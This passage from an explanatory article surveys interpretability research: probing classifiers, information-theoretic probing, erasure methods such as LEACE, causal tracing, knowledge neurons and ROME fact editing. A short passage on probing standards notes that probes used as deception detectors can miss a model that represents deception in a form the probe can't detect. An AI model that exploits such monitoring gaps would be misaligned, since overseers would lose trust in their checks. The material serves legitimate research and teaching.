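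| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech, but the random labels needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. After pruning, the probe for real labels on the model's first layer kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260.

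Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments, a part-of-speech probe reached 97.8 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 percent when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained network and 294,000 bits long for the one with random weights.

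### The case for the strongest probe

All of this work assumes that one should hold the probe back. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. If the aim is to find out how much information an activation R holds about a label T, they said, the natural quantity is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. Nobody can compute the second term exactly. But a probe's average cost in bits is never below it, so subtracting that cost from H(T) gives a figure that is at most the true information. For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT brought the cost down to 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations hold at least about 3.38 bits. A weaker probe would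 only give a lower and less accurate estimate. On this view one should always take the best probe available, however complex.

They also objected to control tasks directly. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training text and the most common label for any new word. Rewarding selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though knowing a language includes memorizing many words.

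They acknowledged an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that measuring how much information BERT's activations hold about syntax reveals something about English rather than about BERT. The activations can't hold more information about syntax than the sentence itself, just as an image classifier's layers can't hold more information than the pixels. If every sentence also gets different activations, which is almost certain, no information is lost, so the activations hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

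A sentence and its activations can still differ in how easily one can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues conceded this and recommended that future work define ease of extraction properly. They also compared BERT with fastText, a type of word vector that ignores context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, since they identify the word as well as its context. But BERT gave higher estimates for parts of speech in only five languages, and its estimate for Turkish was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The probes, trained on limited data, had failed to extract all the information that was there. When probes are imperfect, the difficulty of extraction affects the result even if one doesn't want to measure it.

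Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation holds the structure or the probe has learned the task. They split a probe's average cost into

cost = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL is the extra cost that arises because the probe is not ideal. A low cost can come from a large I, which depends on the activations, or from a small KL, which depends on the probe. These are different things, so the distinction is valid in information-theoretic terms too. They also argued that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with fastText-style baselines have nearly the same error and should rank probes alike.

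Zhu and Rudzicz's evidence for that last claim is weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this high agreement because correlations were about as low between rankings by accuracy and by loss under the same criterion, but such low correlations are better evidence of noisy rankings than of agreement.

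Their derivation also treats the random labels as independent of the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its probe unexpectedly scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made the probe look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Each word's random label is fixed, so it can be predicted from the word's identity, which activations usually encode. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

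The two sides of this dispute measure different things, so no single probe settles it. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone could recover a person's gender from some activations needs a strong probe, but finding out what the next layer of a network could easily extract requires a simple one.

### Information the model has no use for

Even when a property is easy to extract, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless during training. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs and kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a model choose among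 the three answers. They also built a set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison models on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

Then they probed the sentence vectors. They used different words to carry the property in the probe's training and test data, so that memorizing words would not help. The table gives the results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, and guessing would score 50 percent.

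| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training (%) | When it never varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained this network on the full collection, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. But even with random vectors, the probe was about as accurate when tense had varied in the training data (63.8 percent) as when it had not (63.1 percent).

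The researchers selected the past-tense pairs automatically, and their tense labels matched those of the probing benchmark only 89 percent of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. An artificial task avoided this weakness. Its "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and the second string followed from the first if both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c at a random position in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it from the network's vectors well above chance. When the vectors were shorter, the probe's accuracy fell, but the network did the main task just as well. It seems that a network with spare capacity retains details of its input that don't help with its training task. Modern language models may have such capacity, since they use thousands of numbers per token.

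However, Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the ease of extracting a property, measured by description length, correlated with whether a model's predictions were consistent with that property. So a property that is easy to extract may be one the model uses, but finding out requires an intervention.

### Correcting a network with a probe

Giulianelli and colleagues had already tried one in 2018. They worked with a recurrent language model and a probe that predicted whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Models of this kind can go wrong on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where a singular noun stands next to a plural verb. The researchers used the probe's gradient, which gives the change to an activation that would most quickly reduce the probe's error. For a linear probe with weights w pointing towards the correct answer, the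 correction is

h → h + η(1 − p)w

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct number and η sets the size of the step. The more wrong the probe is, the larger the push. Later work on steering vectors also adds a direction to activations, though usually a fixed amount of it.

Belinkov reports that the correction had little effect on the model's predictions in general text but improved them on sentences designed to test agreement. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. The result shows that the model's later computation responds to changes along the probe's direction. It is weaker evidence about what the model relies on without intervention, because the researchers supplied the right answer themselves.

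### Removing a property

The alternative is to remove information from the model and see what it then does worse. The technique began as an attempt to make word vectors fairer. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that the king-and-queen arithmetic also produced "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". They combined the differences between the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "he" into one gender direction. They then removed the component along that direction from the vectors for words that should be neutral, such as "programmer", but not from those for gendered words such as "grandmother".

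One direction may not be enough, because a new classifier can find other traces of the property. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the removal:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and take its weight vector w.
2. Erase w from every activation, as before. When w does not have length one, this leaves h − (h·w / w·w)w. The probe now gives every activation the same score.
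3. Train a new probe on the altered activations.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than guessing.

The second version of the earlier toy example, in which the direction (1, −1) separates true from false perfectly, needs two rounds.

| Sentence | Activation | After round 1 | After round 2 | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| True | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 3) |
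| False | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| False | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (4, 3) |

After the first round, all the points lie on a diagonal line. The true ones are still further along it on average, and a cut between 1 and 2 classifies three of the four points correctly. The second round removes the diagonal too, which erases all the information in the two numbers, whether or not it concerned truth. Real activations have many more dimensions, so the loss is less drastic, but every round deletes a direction that may also carry other information.

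LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a single formula. For a property with two classes it is

h → h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activation's numbers vary together. In the toy example the formula moves each true point one unit to the left and each false point one unit to the right. The classes then coincide, but both coordinates still vary.

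LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to compute it, no linear classifier can predict the property better than a rule that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. Among the linear maps (with an added constant) that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. In the example, setting every first coordinate to 3 would also prevent linear classifiers from predicting the property, but the average squared distance would be twice as large as with LEACE. The guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers, or new data on which the class means differ again.

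### Amnesic probing

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property that a probe finds. They used nullspace projection to remove a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Since removing any direction hurts predictions somewhat, they compared the results with removing the same number of random directions.

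Elazar and colleagues found that the properties probes decoded most accurately were not always the ones whose removal most hurt a model's word predictions. A model could lose a property that probes decoded very accurately and still predict words nearly as well. They concluded that probes do not always identify features a model uses.

The findings of Elazar and colleagues are compatible with those of Giulianelli and colleagues, although Belinkov presents them as contrary. In the sentences that Giulianelli and colleagues designed, a language model can hardly predict the correct verb form without using the number of the subject. Elazar and colleagues tested how several properties affect word prediction in general, and some of those properties may matter very little for that task. Some probes do find features that the model uses, but this doesn't show that any given probe has found one.

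### What a removal can prove

If amnesic probing leaves a model's predictions unchanged, the model may still have been using the erased property, because it may have another copy of the information. Barez and colleagues raise this problem about erasure, and a transformer can easily retrieve such a copy. Suppose a researcher erases the subject's number from the last token's activation at layer 10. At layer 11, attention can retrieve it again from the subject's own token. The model's output then stays the same, even though the model was using the information that the researcher removed.

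The erasure may also be incomplete. Nullspace projection and LEACE keep linear classifiers from detecting a property, but the transformer's next MLP layers are non-linear and might recover it from what is left. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress properties by training the network against a probe, but did not fully succeed.

They nevertheless wrote that if a model keeps its accuracy while a property is suppressed, one can conclude that the property is "not needed". That is defensible if "needed" means that the model can't do the task without the property. But a model that can manage without a piece of information may still act on it when it is available, which matters for a safety test.

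A drop in performance is ambiguous too. If plural subjects tend to come with longer sentences in the training data, erasing number also erases some information about length, and that loss may cause the drop. The drop may also occur because the altered activations are unlike any that the later layers normally receive. Comparing with random directions controls for general damage, and LEACE keeps the change small, but neither can separate two properties that always occur together.

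Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test, activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a sentence that has the property and on one that lacks it, then replaces the second activation's component along the probe's direction with the first's. If the output shifts accordingly, changing that component is enough to influence the answer. Other components may influence it too, and the result depends on the layer and token the researcher chose.

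### Standards for probing in 2026

Barez and colleagues derive six standards for probing studies from this history. Researchers should report control-task baselines, use the simplest probe unless they can justify a more complex one, and test causal relevance by removal or patching. They should also show results across layers, not only the best one, separate claims about what a model encodes from claims about what it uses, and check that findings hold across random seeds and data splits. Voita and Titov found that changing the random seed reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers on parts of speech. The first layer scored 97.48 percent to the second's 97.31 with one seed, and 97.38 to 97.48 with another.

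The survey accepts probes for suggesting hypotheses, for detection, and for auditing a model for sensitive information. But it rejects "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results".

That warning is compatible with the survey's approval of probes as detectors of deception, because someone can read a conversation that a probe flags and find out whether the flag was justified. When the probe doesn't flag a conversation, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a form the probe can't detect, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

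## 2019–2022: locating stored facts

By 2019, probes had found a good deal of grammatical information in BERT's activations. BERT had been trained to fill in blanks in text that included English Wikipedia, and a sentence like "Dante was born in ___" is easier to complete with some knowledge of Dante. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019) therefore tested whether a language model could stand in for a knowledge base, a database of facts in the form (Dante, born-in, Florence).

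Their test, called LAMA, needs no probing classifier. For each relation, they wrote a template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject and hid the object. The model then ranked about 21,000 words for the blank, and Petroni and colleagues counted the fact as known if the right word came first. They used only single-token answers. Most of the facts came from three collections, Google-RE (places and dates of birth, places of death), T-REx (41 relations from the database Wikidata) and ConceptNet (common sense, such as "ravens can fly"). They also rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

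| Source | Stock answers (%) | Conventional system (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with a conventional system that extracts facts from sentences. For Google-RE and T-REx, they gave the conventional system sentences known to express the facts and matched the names for it. BERT did about as well without this help or any extra training. On SQuAD, BERT fell well short of a system built to answer questions.

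### Guessable answers and better prompts

The "stock answers" column shows the best possible score for a model that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answers for the relation. On T-REx that score is 22.0 percent, only about 10 points below BERT-large's. The gap varies widely by type of relation. For one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, stock answers score 1.8 percent and BERT-large scores 74.5. For relations that link many subjects to many objects, stock answers score 22.0 percent and BERT-large scores 24.3. BERT evidently had information about capitals, but its score on the many-to-many relations could come mostly from guessing common answers.

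In some LAMA questions, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "London Jazz Festival is located in ___". In 2019, Pörner and colleagues built a harder version of LAMA by filtering out the easy questions. On this version, according to *CoLAKE* (2020), BERT's score fell from 32.5 to 23.3 percent on T-REx and from 11.4 to 5.7 percent on Google-RE.

Petroni and colleagues also acknowledged that BERT might have learned only that certain subjects and objects tend to appear together, without "understanding" the sentences that connect them. Much of the later work on locating facts has the same ambiguity, since in practice a "stored fact" means an association strong enough to produce the right word.

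The wording of a prompt can raise or lower the score. Petroni and colleagues argued that a single handwritten template gives a lower bound, because another wording might elicit a fact that the first one missed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) supports this with the finding that a more varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. But *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) cites a warning by Zhong and colleagues that prompts constructed from labeled facts may teach the model new knowledge rather than recall what it has. Powerful probing classifiers raise the same problem. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) recounts other researchers' tests of whether answers hold up under negation, distracting text and small changes of wording. It adds that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what left-to-right models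 can recall.

### MLP layers as memories

LAMA tests only a model's output, so it can't show where in the network the answer came from. Researchers had studied attention more than any other part of the transformer, although the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers act as key-value memories, building on a similarity that Sukhbaatar and colleagues had pointed out in 2019.

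Call the rows of an MLP layer's first matrix keys, k₁, k₂ and so on, and the rows of its second matrix values, v₁, v₂ and so on. If the non-linear function between them sets negative numbers to zero, the layer's output for a token's vector x, leaving out constants, is

MLP(x) = max(0, x·k₁)v₁ + max(0, x·k₂)v₂ + …

Each key tests how well the input matches a pattern, and the strength of the match sets how much of the corresponding value the layer adds to the residual stream. Here is a layer with three such memories and the input (2, 1):

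| Key | Match with the input | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
| (−1, 1) | −1, set to 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The output is (1, 6). So far, this interpretation only restates the arithmetic. Finding out whether the keys match anything meaningful requires experiments.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer, and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each of the 160 keys, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that matched it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and an average of 3.6. The patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the retrieved text. One key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in the word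 "substitutes". A key in layer 13 responded to text that stops partway through a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows. Patterns of wording dominated in layers 1 to 9 and patterns of meaning in layers 10 to 16, which roughly matches the order edge probing had found in BERT.

The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores for the words in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final activation, and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's best-matching text. In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched. In the upper layers the match rate rose to only 3.5 percent of the memories, though this was far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

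A layer's output also usually combines many memories. Typically, 10 to 50 percent of a layer's keys are active on a given input, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word is not the top word of any single memory. An average key is therefore active on at least a tenth of all inputs, but the annotators saw only its 25 strongest matches. A key that looks like a detector for television shows may also contribute slightly to many other predictions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the MLP layer as a module that retrieves knowledge, but calls this "one interpretation".

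### Knowledge neurons

If MLP layers are memories, some of them should matter for particular facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for these in the 12-layer version of BERT. A neuron here is one entry of the longer vector inside an MLP layer, so its activation is the match between the input and one key. They scored each neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

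where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. In words, they raised the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps and added up how much the answer's probability responded. As the formula is written, the exact integral is simply P(w̄) − P(0). If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.50 normally and 0.38 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.12.

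A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of the prompt rather than to the fact, so Dai and colleagues used several prompts for each fact, about nine on average, and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. That left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but this number is small because they adjusted their cutoff until the average lay between two and five. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

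Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03 percent, which would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. The same changes to the most active neurons shifted the probability by less than 2 percent. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because the score used to choose a fact's neurons favors those whose removal lowers that probability. The increase from doubling does not follow from the selection in the same way.

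The better evidence comes from text that was not used to select the neurons. Dai and colleagues collected web pages that mentioned both halves of a fact and pages that mentioned only the subject. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the first group and 0.019 on the second. The neurons for Ireland's capital were strongly active on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and much less active on one calling it the most iconic destination in Ireland. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by changing the values attached to about four neurons. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 percent of attempts, compared with none when they changed random neurons. These neurons therefore influence the answer, but setting all of them to zero usually leaves most of the answer's probability in place, so other parts of the network must also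 contribute.

### Causal mediation

A neuron's activation may rarely be zero in normal use. A year earlier, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had instead used a form of activation patching, giving a component the activation it would have on another sentence. They took mediation analysis from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the input, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own weights over the tokens.

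Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of text generators from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", one of the models gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

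To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the activation it has when the word is "man", and recorded how much the ratio changed. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" activation. They could run the same sentence under every condition, whereas a medical researcher can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

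In a related test, they changed "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on just 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads chosen were in layers 4 and 5. An untrained network showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads also affected bias, but in the opposite direction, so they partly cancelled the effects of the rest. The method let researchers rank components by their influence on the output, which a probe's accuracy can't do.

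### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues for the method they adapted to facts. They call their version causal tracing, and they applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The procedure uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the activation of every token at every layer.
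2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The rest of the prompt stays intact, but the model has lost much of the information about which building it concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back a single saved activation, for one token at one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

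If P is the probability of the right answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.35 when the researchers restore the activation of the subject's last token at layer 15. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.25, so restoring one vector recovers half of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which activations can restore the answer.

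Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly, using ten noise samples per fact. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0 percent in the clean runs to about 8.5 percent in the corrupted ones, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The figures below are the average indirect effects at the places where restoration helped most, plus one comparison. The last figure is derived from the restored probability of 16.5 percent given in the paper's appendix.

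| What they restored | Where | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One activation | subject's last token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten layers' MLP outputs | subject's last token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten layers' attention outputs | subject's last token | 1.6 |
| Ten layers' attention outputs | prompt's last token, around layer 32 | about 8 |

Restoring activations at the end of the prompt helps, as expected, because the prediction is computed from them. The new finding was the peak at the subject's last token, in the middle layers and well before the prediction. The figures for MLP and attention outputs come from restoring ten neighboring layers at once, since restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect. The recall of a fact was therefore spread over several layers even where it was most concentrated. The appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 percent for the single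 activation at layer 15, which would imply an effect of 6.5 points rather than 8.7, and does not explain the difference.

A restored activation might help because it identifies the prompt's subject for later layers. To separate this from recall of the fact, Meng and colleagues restored activations at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention outputs did not produce this change. So the early activations at this token seem to identify the subject, and the model needs the middle MLP layers to turn that into something that helps predict "Seattle".

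From this they hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a vector identifying the subject, at its last token, and add remembered properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. They tested the hypothesis by rewriting a fact in one layer's weights. Researchers later disputed whether tracing helps to choose that layer.

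Meng and colleagues found their peak in the middle layers, at the subject, whereas Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers. The results are compatible because Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, several words after the subject. Neither result shows that a fact is stored in one place in the network.

### Objections to the noise

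Vig and colleagues replaced a word with another real word. Causal tracing instead adds noise, which gives the model vectors that correspond to no word, so the later layers may respond in ways they never would to ordinary text. The restored run is even less like ordinary processing because it combines one clean activation with many corrupted ones. Noise also removes nearly all information about the subject, including the fact that it is a landmark. Swapping "Space Needle" for "Eiffel Tower" would preserve that fact and show only which activations distinguish Seattle from Paris. Maps made with the two methods may therefore differ.

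Meng and colleagues tested several variations of the corruption. They usually add noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. When they reduced the noise to match the vectors' standard deviation, the total effect was too small to trace anything, so the method depends on heavy corruption. They could still trace facts with noise that matched the mean and covariance of real word vectors, though the effects were smaller, and the pattern persisted when they also corrupted the token after the subject. These checks make it unlikely that the peak is specific to one kind of noise, but they don't show that it would remain if the subject were swapped for another real one.

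The averages also hide exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it seemed to be "Madame", which suggests that the model guessed France from a French title. A trace can locate what produced a right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered the fact or guessed correctly, the same weakness that the filtered version of LAMA exposed.

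### How the answer is put together

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied recall without adding noise. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), each on about 1,200 prompts it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). At chosen layers, they stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier tokens and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation (ownership) before it receives information about the subject (Beats Music).

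Geva and colleagues then examined what the subject's last token holds by that stage. They converted its activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The model's starting vectors for the subject scored much lower, and cancelling the outputs of different layers showed that the early MLP layers were the main source of these words. The measure is loose, since a word that appears in an article about Iron Man doesn't necessarily reflect a fact about him.

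On this account, recall has three steps. Early MLP layers gather many associations with the subject before the model processes what the prompt asks about it. Information about the requested relation then moves to the last token. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to select the right attribute. Geva and colleagues observed this last step in about 70 percent of predictions.

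The attention heads that extract the answer often have links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so part of the knowledge is in attention too. This revises one part of the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues, which was that attention copies what the MLP layers recall.

How much early attention contributes may also depend on the model. Meng and colleagues had noticed that early attention at the subject's last token seemed to matter more in GPT-J and a related model than in GPT-2. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, the early MLP layers again had large effects. In a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had a larger effect than the MLP layers.

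Tests on the Qwen models gave conflicting results. Freezing early attention in its corrupted state, as Meng and colleagues had done, barely reduced the effect of restoring an activation. Choe and colleagues concluded that freezing does not suppress attention enough. When they set the attention output to zero instead, the result was consistent with the tracing. The effect might also have persisted under freezing because the models could produce the answer another way. In either case, a location found in GPT-2 XL is weak evidence about where a different family of models stores the same fact.

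## 2022–2026: rewriting facts, and whether location matters

Causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues tested this by rewriting facts in one such layer with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix. They did not intend ROME as a practical way to keep models up to date. Open Philanthropy supported the work with an AI alignment grant.

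The idea behind the edit came from image generation. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau and colleagues treated one layer of an image generator as a memory and changed a single rule in it while preserving the others as far as possible. They had to find the new weights by optimization because the layer was convolutional, whereas Meng and colleagues could calculate them for an MLP layer with an exact formula.

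### Deriving the edit

ROME changes W, the second matrix of an MLP layer. W multiplies a vector of neuron activations, k, and the layer adds the output, Wk, to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treated the whole vector k as a key and the whole output Wk as its value, which makes W a linear associative memory. Geva and colleagues had earlier treated each neuron as a separate memory.

Let K be a matrix whose columns are all the stored keys, and V a matrix of their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the W with the smallest total squared error between WK and V, which implies

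WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

They look for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps this error as small as possible but gives exactly Ŵk = v for one new pair. The standard method for minimizing under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

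The numerator is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the layer currently returns. Nobody knows which keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

The remaining unknowns are k and v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they run it on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last token, which gives k. For v, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" after the prompt about the building's location. A second term in the objective penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", to keep the model from describing the building as something else. They change the weights only after computing both vectors.

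### An edit by hand

Take a layer with

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]],

let C be the identity matrix, and suppose that the subject's key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 3). The layer currently returns (2, 0) for this key, so the gap is (−2, 3). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−2, 3), and the edited matrix is

Ŵ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−2, 0], [3, 0]] = [[0, 0], [3, 1]].

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 3), as intended. A subject with the key (0, 1) still gets (0, 1), because its key is at right angles to the edited one. But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the edited one, now gets (0, 2.6) instead of (1.2, 0.8). The edit shifts every output along the same vector Λ, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches C⁻¹k. In a real language model, this could make the model say that a similar building is in Paris too.

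The matrix C is meant to limit such leaks. Suppose the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that C = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]. Then C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75), and the edited matrix is [[0, 1.5], [3, −1.25]]. The key (0.6, 0.8) returns (1.2, 0.8), as it did before the edit. However, (0, 1), which was not stored, now returns (1.5, −1.25) instead of (0, 1). The formula protects the keys in the sample by allowing larger changes to the outputs for other keys. When the sample has many more keys than dimensions, the formula can't protect all the keys in it fully.

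### How well ROME worked

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. After the edits, GPT-2 XL's top prediction was the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time, up from 22.2 percent. The edits also carried over well to paraphrased questions, though two editing networks trained on zsRE did better. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2 percent, but it barely changed with any method. A fact picked at random from a large pool rarely resembles the edited one, so this test would miss most unintended changes to other facts.

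They therefore built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Each record comes with paraphrases and with questions about neighbors, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay. An edit counts as effective if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. That is easier than making it the top prediction. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

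| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Also in paraphrases (%) | Neighbors still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND, a network that predicts weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
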